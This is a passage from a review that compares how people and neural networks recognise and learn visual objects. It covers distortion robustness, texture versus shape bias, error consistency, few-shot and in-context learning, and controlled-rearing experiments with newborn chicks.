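Crowder and Malik (2022), in *Robustness of Humans and Machines on Object Recognition with Extreme Image Transformations*, tested themselves and three convolutional networks on small photographs from CIFAR-100. The networks were ResNet-50, the deeper ResNet-101, and VOneResNet-50, whose first stage imitates cells in the primary visual cortex. Crowder and Malik trained a separate copy of each network for every setting of every distortion, using 50,000 photographs distorted in that way, but practised on only 17 pictures themselves.

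The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the settings of each distortion. People and networks saw the same pictures, about five per setting. The last column shows whichever network did best.

| Distortion | People | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 |
| Pixels moved anywhere in the picture | 69 | 50 |
| Square blocks moved | 90 | 27 |
| Pixels moved within their blocks | 68 | 30 |
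| Pixels moved within blocks, and blocks moved | 48 | 47 |
| Rows of pixels laid end to end | 0 | 80 |

Crowder and Malik conclude that people are much more robust than networks, but the two did different tasks. People chose from five labels, so guessing would give 20 percent. The networks had learned 100 categories, and Crowder and Malik do not report narrowing their choices. When every pixel moved, the authors scored 37.5 percent, less than twice the guessing rate. ResNet-50 scored 18.8 percent on the full test set, almost 19 times the guessing rate for 100 categories.

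The networks were also weak. ResNet-50 recognised only 47.8 percent of the ordinary photographs in the full CIFAR-100 test set, compared with 86.4 percent for the small single-pixel transformer of Nguyen and colleagues. The same few photographs appeared under different distortions, so the authors may have remembered some of them.

The second study, *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, fixed some of these problems. It analysed answers from 30 of 32 volunteers, who chose from the same ten categories as the networks. The photographs were larger (320 by 320 pixels). Each network again trained on the distortion it would face, now with 9,469 photographs, while the volunteers practised on 11 pictures in total. The researchers also added distortions that divide a photograph into irregular regions and shuffle pixels within or between them. These regions tend to follow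 the outlines of objects.

| Distortion | People (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 86 |
| Half of the pixels moved anywhere | 100 | 84 |
| 80 percent of the pixels moved anywhere | 64 | 61 |
| All pixels moved anywhere | 13 | 47 |
| Blocks 80 or 160 pixels wide moved | 100 | 86 |
| Blocks 20 or 40 pixels wide moved | 43 | 86 |
| Half of the pixels moved within their blocks | 83 | 83 |
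| All pixels moved within their blocks | 25 | 68 |
| Half of the pixels moved within blocks, and blocks moved | 48 | 80 |
| All pixels moved within blocks, and blocks moved | 17 | 61 |
| Half of the pixels moved within regions | 87 | 73 |
| All pixels moved within regions | 53 | 59 |
| Pixels moved between regions | 23 | 47 |
| Rows of pixels laid end to end | 11 | 76 |

People did better than ResNet-50 when large pieces of the photograph survived or when enough pixels stayed in place to show the object. ResNet-50 did better, often by more than 30 points, when the pieces were small or every pixel moved. ResNet-101 scored about the same as ResNet-50. VOneResNet-50 scored about 5 percent on most of the region shuffles, half of what guessing would score, so its training had probably failed.

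The table uses the full test set for ResNet-50 because people saw only three pictures per setting. ResNet-50 recognised two of the three undistorted pictures, and one more or one fewer would have changed its score by 33 points. The human scores also depend on the choice of pictures. When half of the pixels moved within blocks 40, 80 or 160 pixels wide, people scored 100, 47 and 99 percent. The 47 percent score is probably due to a hard picture. The paper describes the difference between people and networks as statistically significant, but its test across all conditions gives a p-value of 0.12 for both ResNets.

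Neither study specifies whether every picture was shuffled in the same way. In both, each pixel has a set chance of moving, which suggests a new shuffle for each picture. If so, a network that scores 47 percent after all the pixels have moved must be using the overall colours, since nothing else survives. People scored close to the guessing rate of 10 percent, much as Katkov and colleagues' participants ignored the proportions of light and dark spots in a texture. However, nobody had told the volunteers that colour would help, or given them thousands of examples to learn this from.

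Laying the rows end to end, by contrast, rearranges every picture in the same way. It separates the red, green and blue values but keeps horizontal neighbours together, so it is milder than a random fixed permutation. ResNet-50 lost about 11 points, while people could only guess. This test is the closest in either study to the scrambled digits, and it too compares a trained network with people who had almost no training.

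### Training on one distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested networks with and without such training to find out how much it matters, in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They collected 82,880 human answers to photographs with twelve kinds of distortion, including blur, noise, rotation and low contrast. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. People and networks both chose from 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair.

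Three networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people when only the colours changed. People did better under all the other distortions, slightly for low contrast and by more for noise, blur and rotation. As the distortion grew, the networks also increasingly gave the same few answers. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 labelled almost every image "bottle", while people spread their answers over all the categories.

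Geirhos and colleagues then trained a copy of ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. Each copy beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, but training on one kind of noise did not help with another. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored no better than guessing on uniform noise, which makes every pixel slightly lighter or darker by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

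Networks trained on many distortions still did poorly on a new one. One network trained on every distortion except uniform noise, and another on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Each did well on the eight kinds of picture it had trained on but scored only 11 to 14 percent on the noise it hadn't seen. Guessing would give about 6 percent, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70 percent.

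ResNet-50's architecture can therefore handle each of these distortions with suitable training, which the ordinary networks lacked. But training on some distortions barely improves a network's robustness to others, and no network can be trained on every possible distortion. People coped with manipulations they had never seen before, although a lifetime of seeing in rain, at dusk and through dirty windows may have prepared them.

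Every network in the two shuffling studies was a specialist of this kind, so its score measures how well it can learn one distortion. The scores for people measure how well ordinary vision copes with an unfamiliar distortion.

### Texture and shape

One explanation for the networks' failures is that they recognise objects by surface texture, which noise and blur easily destroy. In 2019 Geirhos and others tested this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly named the shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture. Many researchers took this as evidence that such networks have a built-in texture bias.

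*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticises the design of that experiment. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more weight in a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture. It also contained colours and bits of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. A forced choice between two cues shows which one a viewer prefers, but not how well the viewer would do without it.

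Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Twenty people saw photographs from 16 categories for 200 milliseconds and chose each one's category from written names. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its overall shape, while a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts the shapes of its parts. A smoothing filter that keeps edges weakens texture. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

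| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on photographs shuffled on the finer grid. The shuffled pieces keep their texture, so a network that used only texture would have done well. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, came closest to people in all four conditions.

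The experiment is better evidence that these networks use shape than that they do not need texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in a photograph, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The shuffle also adds false edges at the seams. A larger drop in accuracy under shuffling could therefore simply mean that the shuffle was the stronger distortion. The comparison between people and networks is more reliable because both were tested on the same distortions. However, the researchers had picked most of the photographs by how confidently a ResNet-50 recognised them.

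In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) avoid unequal distortions by making both pictures in a pair from the same pieces. They used an image generator to produce sets of 16 square patches that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets a point only if it names both animals correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs.

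Of the 86 networks tested, the best came close to the human score. Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted this score poorly. A transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 76 percent on ImageNet but got 24 percent of the pairs right. Another transformer of the same design, trained on pictures with text, scored 75 percent on ImageNet and got 78 percent of the pairs right. BagNet, a convolutional network that can use only small windows of the picture, scored near chance.

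Doshi and colleagues also criticise the cue-conflict score because it rises whenever a network uses texture less, even if it uses shape no better. Several methods of training networks to favour shape raised that score considerably but barely improved performance on the anagrams. To see how the successful networks worked, the researchers restricted attention inside one of them. Its anagram score collapsed when each patch could use information only from patches up to two steps away, especially if the restriction applied to the middle layers. The score hardly changed when patches could use only information from farther away.

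Two papers from July 2026 look for human-like processing in tasks other than naming objects. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines how 25 transformers separate an object from its background. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from each network's internal activity, whether a patch belonged to the object. When they replaced all the textures in the photographs with random ones, the classifier worked as well as before for several networks, so the information it used in those networks came from shape. Most of the networks favoured regions that were surrounded or bulged outwards, as people do, but showed no clear preference for symmetrical ones. Networks with random weights did much worse, so this ability depends on training. The researchers did not test people on the same pictures.

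de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, showed 51 people three textures at a time and asked which was the odd one out. The internal activity of three transformers predicted people's performance better than that of VGG-19, a convolutional network. The paper suggests that architecture may explain the difference, but the networks also differed in what they had trained to do. It describes all four as trained on ImageNet, whereas two of the transformers, CLIP and DINO-v2, learned from much larger collections.

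Neural networks, including convolutional ones, are therefore not inevitably biased towards texture. A trained network's texture bias also does not show which features it would use while learning new categories, or whether its concepts match people's.

### Equal accuracy and different errors

A network can match people's accuracy by a quite different method. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell whether a line drawing contained a closed outline. It was right on 99.95 percent of new drawings, compared with 88 percent for people. This does not show that it had learned what a closed outline is, because its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines. BagNet could also solve the original task with nearly 90 percent accuracy without ever processing a whole outline, because a short line with a loose end was a reliable sign that the outline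 was open.

Another way to compare methods is to check whether people and networks fail on the same pictures. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in 2020, measures this while allowing for coincidence. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of pictures equal to

c = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

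If the share on which they actually agree in this way is a, error consistency is

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c).

Suppose a person and a network each recognise 80 of 100 pictures. The agreement expected by chance, c, is then 0.68. If both miss the same 20 pictures, the observed agreement, a, is 1, and κ, which corrects for chance, is also 1. If no picture is missed by both, a is 0.6 and κ is −0.25, even though their accuracy hasn't changed. A stricter measure, misclassification agreement, counts how often they gave the same wrong answer on the pictures both got wrong.

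These measures depend on how hard the pictures are, because easy pictures produce few errors to compare and impossible ones leave everyone guessing. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore rank distortions by how much they lower people's accuracy. They convert each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), subtract the average for undistorted pictures from the average for distorted ones, and divide by the standard deviation for undistorted pictures. For example, if accuracy falls from 95 to 70 percent and the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is about −4.2. This puts blur and noise on one scale, although their settings can't be compared directly.

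The scores fell into four groups, ranging from distortions that barely affected people to distortions that left them guessing. Xu and colleagues exclude the last group when comparing errors, because people no longer agree with one another. By this standard, the photographs in which every pixel moved can show that a network is more accurate than people, but not whether it errs in the same way.

Under mild distortions, convolutional networks made errors more like people's than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe distortions, the transformers' errors were more like people's, and the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero for blur and uniform noise. Networks trained on pictures and text, such as CLIP, did relatively well under both mild and severe distortions. But no network's errors matched people's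 as closely as people's errors matched one another's.

Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, compare errors in another way, using a theory of how much information a signal must carry. With 16 equally common categories, an observer needs log₂16 = 4 bits of information per picture to be right every time, and none to guess. In between, some mistakes matter less than others. If X is the true category, Y the answer, and d(X, Y) the cost of confusing them, the least information needed to keep the average cost at or below D is

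R(D) = min I(X; Y), subject to average d(X, Y) ≤ D,

where I(X; Y) is the information that the answer gives about the category. Caglar and colleagues inferred the costs from the confusions each observer actually made, treating rare confusions as costly. They then measured how steep and how sharply curved the resulting graph of R(D) was. High curvature means that a small change in the tolerated cost can abruptly change how much information the observer needs.

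CLIP's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's across the distortions, but its graph was steeper and more sharply curved. Training on many kinds of distortion raised a network's accuracy above people's and lowered its curvature below theirs. None of the 18 networks matched people in both efficiency and curvature. Such training can therefore make a network as accurate as people without making its errors more like theirs.

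The two studies disagree on which networks are most like people. In Caglar and colleagues' analysis, the curvature of vision transformers did not differ significantly from people's, while CLIP's did. By Xu and colleagues' measures, CLIP and similar networks were among the closest to people, and transformers trained only on pictures were the furthest from people under mild distortions. Whether a network's vision counts as human-like thus depends on the measure as well as the pictures.

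On this evidence, the best networks are roughly as accurate as people on many distorted photographs but still make different mistakes. Both studies used human answers from 2018 and 2021 and networks that are several years old, so their findings may not apply to the strongest networks of late 2026.

### The same wiring with different training

A recognition test cannot isolate an architectural prior, because training can greatly change a network's score while its architecture stays the same. In Burgert and colleagues' test with a shuffled 6 by 6 grid, ResNet-50 kept 28 percent of its accuracy after basic training and 62 percent after modern training. *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* used an easier set of ten categories. After training on photographs cut into an 8 by 8 grid and shuffled, ResNet-50 scored 86.8 percent on photographs shuffled the same way,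 slightly more than the 86.2 percent it scored on intact photographs after ordinary training.

The features a network relies on also depend on the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on medical images and on satellite photographs. The network relied most on colour in many of the medical collections, and more on texture in the satellite photographs than in the other kinds of image.

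Researchers can change a network's wiring while holding its training fixed, or the reverse, but they can do neither with an adult. Funke and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with puzzles that ask whether two shapes are the same. Earlier researchers had found that small networks without feedback connections failed to learn these puzzles, and suggested that people succeed because their brains have feedback. But ResNet-50, which also has no feedback, solved them all with high accuracy after Funke and colleagues trained it on 28,000 examples of each. With only 1,000 examples, it did worse on these puzzles than on ones about where shapes are.

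People need only a few examples, but they have been comparing shapes all their lives. Funke and colleagues point out that a human visual system trained from scratch on the two kinds of puzzle might also have more trouble with the kind that networks find harder.

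## People and networks learning the same new task

In learning tests, people and networks get the same new material, but adults bring expectations from a lifetime of experience. Some researchers have measured these expectations by removing them one at a time. Others have trained networks on photographs first to give them prior experience too.

### Video games without familiar objects

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The players knew the controls but not the goal. Dubey and colleagues then changed how things looked while keeping the layout, the rewards and the shortest route the same. For each version they recruited 120 people online, and nobody played more than once.

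| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
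| All visual clues to objects are hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the misleading version, the enemy and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, and the ladder looked like fire. People did worse on this version than on the one with plain blocks, so they had trouble setting their expectations aside. They also used the objects' appearance to guess the goal. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did so when the key and door were plain blocks.

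Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important expectation is that distinct objects are worth exploring, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. The table supports this ranking only weakly, because the versions build on one another. The plain blocks added 2.5 minutes, and adding decoys to them added another 3.4. The disguised version added 2.9 minutes, and making every platform in it look different added another 2.9.

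Dubey and colleagues compared people with a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. The full game was too hard for the agent, so it played a smaller one. Forty people finished the small game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played a version whose textures had no familiar meaning, and they needed about two minutes and 6,500 presses. The agent needed about 4 million actions for either version. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the figure made no significant difference to the agent, but giving every platform a different look nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers attribute the increase to the agent's convolutional network, which has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike.

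The agent started without any knowledge of keys or ladders, so it had no such knowledge to lose when their pictures were replaced. Its steady performance makes it unlikely that the altered games were simply harder to see. However, this evidence comes from the smaller game, and the averages include only successful runs.

Even without visual clues, people learned much faster than the agent. At the pace of the small game, 20 minutes of play is about 60,000 key presses, whereas the agent took 4 million in an easier game. Players still knew how falling and arrow keys work, and many reported that they could finish only by memorising the game. The true average may be longer than 20 minutes, because many players gave up even after the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

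Strong expectations can also be a disadvantage. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, while an agent that moved at random found almost four times as much reward in hidden places.

The experiment measures how much prior expectations help but doesn't show where they come from. Knowledge of keys and doors must come from experience. The tendency to divide a scene into objects appears by about two months of age, so it could be inherited, learned early, or both.

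### Learning new objects from a few views

Networks can also start with useful knowledge. Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, compared people with networks already trained on ImageNet photographs. The study used 128 unfamiliar, computer-generated three-dimensional objects, paired into 64 tasks of 100 trials each. In each trial, a picture of one object from the pair appeared for about 200 milliseconds, and the learner pressed one of two keys and found out whether the choice was right. No picture appeared twice, and the object's size, position, angle and background varied.

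Seventy people took part, with 50 sessions for each task. On the first trial they could only guess, but after one example they were right 65 percent of the time. By the last trial they had reached 87 percent. Some pairs remained difficult, and accuracy on the hardest tenth averaged about 65 percent.

Each model had two stages. The first was one layer of a trained network, which converted a picture into a list of numbers x and never changed during the experiment. The second computed a score for each key by multiplying these numbers by a set of weights w and adding up the results. After feedback, a simple rule changed the weights:

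w ← w + βx.

The number β depends on the feedback and the rule. Each weight changes in proportion to its input, as in gradient descent for a single unit, so a positive β raises that key's score for similar pictures. Lee and DiCarlo combined each of 344 layers from 19 kinds of network with each of seven such rules, which gave 2,408 models.

The best 1 percent of these models came fairly close to people's learning curves, with a typical error of 0.08 in accuracy. Noise in the human data would give even a perfect model an error of about 0.05. The pairs that were difficult for people also tended to be difficult for the models. The choice of layer accounted for 99.8 percent of the variation in how well the models matched people, and the choice of learning rule for less than 0.1 percent. Later layers generally matched better. Within this family of models, the bias that matters therefore lies almost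 entirely in the features the learner already has, rather than in the rule for learning from feedback.

Every model was worse than people over the first five trials, although many matched or beat them by the end. A second experiment examined this early stage with 32 pairs. People practised on one picture of each object for ten trials and then saw altered versions. They recognised the objects almost perfectly after changes in position, background, contrast or rotation within the picture plane. The best models from the first experiment did worse than people when the objects changed size or when the pictures had blur, deleted pixels or added noise.

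These early differences could come from the features, from a faster human learning process, or from practice at learning. Twenty-two people did all 64 tasks and could have become better at learning new pairs, while each model started every task from scratch. Accuracy also varied widely between people. Five of those 22 were reliably more accurate than the best model, averaging 92 percent compared with its 88 percent.

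Such a model would probably learn scrambled digits poorly, because its fixed features come from ordinary photographs and only the final weights can change. If adults learn in a similar way over minutes or hours, they would have the same difficulty. Ivan's convolutional networks, by contrast, could adjust all their layers to the scrambled images.

### Which features predict people's choices

A simple learner on top of fixed features can also predict individual choices. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave people two tasks with photographs of everyday things. In one, 91 people decided which of two cartoon dinosaurs would want each of 120 pictured gifts. For each participant, the right answer depended on one of three features: how metallic, food-related or animal-related the picture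 was. In the other, 82 people chose between two pictures 60 times, trying to earn as many points as possible. The points depended on one of the same features. No picture appeared twice.

People quickly found the relevant feature. Demircan and colleagues then took the internal features of 86 pretrained networks and trained a simple linear model on the same pictures and answers that each participant had seen so far. They measured how well the model's estimates predicted the person's next choice with

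R² = 1 − L(model)/L(random),

where L is the negative log-likelihood, which is smaller when a model gives higher probabilities to the choices people actually made. A score of 0 is no better than tossing a coin. The best scores were roughly 0.15. For a choice between two options, this corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of about 55 percent instead of 50. Part of the remaining unpredictability must be due to people guessing or losing concentration.

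CLIP networks, which are trained on captioned images, took the top seven places for predicting people's choices in the gift task and the top six in the points task. Several predicted choices better than the features the researchers had used to set the right answers. Networks with more training images and more adjustable weights tended to predict choices better.

The main confound is that the CLIP networks had also trained on some of the largest collections. Demircan and colleagues therefore compared networks of the same size that had trained on the same collection, either by matching pictures to captions or by matching altered copies of the same picture. The networks trained with captions still predicted people better. But captions add information about meaning, and the tasks were about meaning, so the result may not apply to categories that depend on an object's outline.

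Making a network more human-like in one respect did not reliably improve its predictions of people's choices. None of the three methods that use human judgements to adjust networks improved the predictions consistently, and networks that relied on the same parts of pictures as people tended to make worse predictions.

### When another feature predicts better than shape

In Lee and DiCarlo's tasks, the pictures were grey and the backgrounds random, so a learner could use little except the object's shape. In a 2022 study, Malhotra and others had people and networks learn categories of unfamiliar figures made from patches or coloured segments. Each category had its own overall shape and a second identifying feature, such as a patch in a certain place or a segment of a certain colour, so learners could use either. In some conditions, the second feature predicted the category better than shape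 did.

People relied on shape and could not learn to use some non-shape features at all. Convolutional networks used whichever feature best predicted the category. Their preference for texture in ordinary photographs could have caused this, so Malhotra and others first trained networks on pictures in which shape identified the object and texture did not. These networks still relied on the non-shape feature in the new task, even when only one of the 50 layers of a ResNet-50 could still change.

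Malhotra and others argue that people's preference for shape comes from the architecture of their visual system and from limits on attention and learning. They reason that if the preference came from the statistics of the images people have seen, networks with suitable earlier training should also keep relying on shape, and people should abandon shape when another feature works better.

A calculation illustrates the second point. Suppose a patch always gives the right category and shape gives it in 80 percent of examples. The rule "go by shape, with some exceptions" then gives each label a probability of 0.8 when shape is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, while the patch rule gives every label a probability of 1. After ten examples, two of them exceptions, the evidence favours the patch by (1/0.8)⁸ × (1/0.2)², or about 149 to 1. After thirty examples with the same proportion of exceptions,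 it favours the patch by about 3.3 million to 1. By then, even a person who initially favoured shape by a million to one should have switched, if they noticed the patch and kept track of it.

When people fail to learn some features, it is therefore more likely that they overlook them or cannot keep track of them. A learned preference among features that they notice equally well would not easily explain the failure. But experience can teach people what to overlook. A child who learns thousands of names for things may stop checking whether one small patch is always in the same place, because the patch's position hardly ever matters.

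The test with frozen layers does not rule out this kind of learning. The earlier training trained the networks not to rely on texture, but it did not train them to ignore the position of a patch or the colour of a segment. Freezing the layers preserved the available features, but the last layer could still give a large weight to any feature that helped. A network's training would be closer to human experience if it included many successive category-learning tasks in which shape was usually the right choice, so that the network learned how to learn new categories.

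### Models that learn from examples in context

Some large models now have something like this experience. Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, can learn a new category from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. The way a model learns from these examples comes from its earlier training.

In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o on photographs of simple toy shapes. In one task, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube, for which either name fitted the examples. Overall, the models went by shape more than colour, as people do. This preference was usually stronger with pictures than with written descriptions, and it weakened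 when the descriptions mentioned colour before shape. The size and even the direction of these effects varied between models and tasks.

A network can thus learn to prefer shape without the wiring of the human visual system. A single network's preference depends on word order, so architecture alone cannot determine it. But colour and shape predicted the category equally well in these tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the models would keep relying on shape after colour had proved the better predictor, as people did in the study by Malhotra and others. Allen and colleagues also did not test human participants.

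Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, compared models with people directly. They used an image generator to create pictures of 90 things and gave each thing an invented name. Thirty were familiar, 30 were combinations such as a boar and a toaster, and 30 resembled nothing in the real world. They then altered the pictures in up to 20 steps, for instance by deforming the shape, removing parts or changing the texture. Thirty people each judged 80 pairs. For each pair, they saw the original with its name and an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the same task.

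Both people and models were less likely to extend a name to an object whose shape had changed than to one whose texture had changed, but the models extended names to many altered objects that people rejected. In a separate test, the models also had trouble using an invented name for an object they had already learned, such as a chair. Similarly, children are reluctant to accept a second name for a familiar object.

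The comparison with people relied on ratings alone, so the models' broader use of names could partly reflect a tendency to agree with the question. The researchers also checked 100 of the more complex alterations to the pictures by hand and found 18 of them faulty or unsuitable. The five models were small or older by the standards of late 2026.

Learning from a prompt also differs from learning through a series of trials. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025), which used abstract tangram figures, people went through the trials one after another, while the models did not. According to the review *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), people and transformers learning to match images with labels nevertheless both relied on the current context when the training material was varied and more on memory when it was repetitive. When the material changed, people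 were better than transformers at keeping the old strategy available and returned to it quickly.

*Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) provides more evidence for learned expectations. Its model, ERMI, learns expectations from practice tasks that a language model generated to resemble real ones. ERMI and people had difficulty learning the same kinds of category. Claude 2, an older language model given written descriptions of geometric figures, did not show this pattern. Learned expectations can therefore produce human-like difficulties with abstract categories, but this comparison did not test vision.

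### Rules and matching statistics

People may also expect a simple rule behind what they see. In *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?* (2017), seven people each needed fewer than 20 examples to work out that a category depended on symmetry, while a convolutional network still made mistakes on new pictures after 40,000 examples. But the people already knew what symmetry was and only had to realise that it mattered, whereas the network had to learn to detect it.

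Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, designed a control for such comparisons. In their game, a player had to uncover all the red tiles in a 7-by-7 grid of covered tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. One of eight rules determined the arrangement of the red tiles, which might form a rectangle, a symmetrical pattern or two copies of the same shape.

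For each rule, the researchers also made boards that had similar statistics but did not necessarily follow the rule. They first trained a fully connected network to predict the colour of a hidden tile from all the others. Then, starting from a random board, they hid one tile, used the network to estimate the probability that it was red, and chose its colour at random with that probability. They went through all 49 tiles this way 20 times. The resulting boards closely matched the rule-made boards in the number of red tiles and, with two exceptions, in how often neighbouring tiles shared a colour.

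Eight hundred people each played 24 boards, with 50 people for each of the 16 kinds of board. The networks played the same boards after two million practice games on other boards of the same kind. People did better on boards made by a rule than on the matched boards, and the networks did the opposite. People also beat the networks on seven of the eight kinds of rule-made board but did worse than them on seven of the eight kinds of matched board. Three other network designs, including a transformer, also did better overall on the matched boards.

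There were exceptions for both people and networks. Symmetry gave people no significant advantage, although it had been easy to spot in the 2017 experiment, where whole pictures were visible. The main network did better with the rule for rectangles and crosses.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that people tend to look for abstract rules, while these networks learn statistical patterns. In some cases, networks trained only on rule-made boards did better on the matched boards, which supports this view. But a neural network had produced the matched boards, so they may contain the kinds of pattern that other networks learn easily. The human advantage may also have little to do with learning during the game, because people had no practice games but already knew about rectangles and pyramids and could recognise these shapes from a few tiles. The networks started from random weights, so the results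 do not show how well large pretrained models would do.

### From photographs to abstract art and noise

If people learn quickly because they know what the world looks like, they should learn more slowly as images become less natural. Gontier, Jordan and Petrovici (2022), in *DELAUNAY*, proposed to test this in three steps. People and networks would first learn to classify realistic objects, then abstract paintings by artist, and finally images without natural structure, such as QR codes or digits with shuffled pixels. At each step, the researchers would compare how many examples people and networks needed. In the second step, they could also compare art experts with novices. The researchers expect people to lose much of their advantage as the images become less natural.

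For the second step, they collected 11,503 images of abstract works by 53 artists, about 217 per artist. They reported no data from people. Their only learning result is for ResNet-152, a convolutional network that started from random weights and trained on 9,202 of the images. It named the right artist for 29.7 percent of new works, compared with 3.3 percent for always choosing the artist with the most works. Accuracy for individual artists ranged from 0 to 69 percent. The network often confused the sculptor Naum Gabo with his brother Antoine Pevsner, whose work is very similar.

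This result shows that the paintings differ in ways that can be learned, but a single score after training does not measure learning speed. The three steps also differ in ways other than naturalness. Adults already know most everyday objects, so in the first step they would mainly be matching familiar categories to labels. Unfamiliar objects like those of Lee and DiCarlo would make the first step fairer. Some artists also changed style considerably, which could make the second step hard for any learner.

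Shuffling also hinders convolutional networks, so a drop in people's performance would not by itself distinguish people from those networks. A fully connected network would be a steadier baseline because it learns shuffled digits as well as unshuffled ones.

The closest human data for the third step come from random patterns. Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *The role of capacity constraints in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that people learn such patterns extremely slowly or not at all, even when there are only a few, whereas convolutional networks can learn very large collections of them. They attribute the difference to the networks' excess capacity. The result fits the prediction for unnatural images, but it is also consistent with a limit on memory, because random patterns in the same category have nothing in common and must be memorised one by one. Shuffled digits,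 by contrast, share a pattern within each category. People's difficulty also depends on the patterns and the amount of practice. The students in Bennett and colleagues' study learned to identify ten smooth noise textures after hundreds of trials.

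## Animals and networks raised on the same restricted visual experience

Researchers cannot tell from testing adults whether a preference such as favouring shape over colour is inherited or learned, because every adult has years of visual experience. Infants have seen less, but researchers cannot ethically control what an infant sees.

In controlled rearing, researchers determine everything an animal sees from the start of its life. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* explains that most laboratory animals are unsuitable because newborn monkeys, rats and pigeons need a parent and learn from looking at it. A chick can walk on its first day and needs no parent. It also imprints, meaning it becomes attached to an object it sees in its first days and tries to stay near it. Researchers can therefore find out which objects a chick recognises without training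 it.

### One object in a white room

Justin Wood used this method in 2013 with 35 chicks that hatched in darkness. Each chick lived alone in a white chamber with screens on two opposite sides. For a week, the only object it saw was a virtual one about 8 cm long, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds.

In the second week, the familiar object appeared on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other for 20 minutes of every hour. Wood showed the familiar object from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new to the chick, and counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near that object. With these objects, a new viewpoint could change the picture more than swapping one object for the other, so a chick that compared pictures pixel by pixel would often have chosen wrongly. The chicks recognised their object from both familiar and new viewpoints, and Wood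 concluded that newborn brains contain powerful mechanisms for recognising objects.

### The same room for a transformer

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested whether a network could learn the task from the same surroundings. They built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A virtual chick moved around it, turned its head in all directions and recorded 80,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, at ten images a second. They then trained a vision transformer on these images alone.

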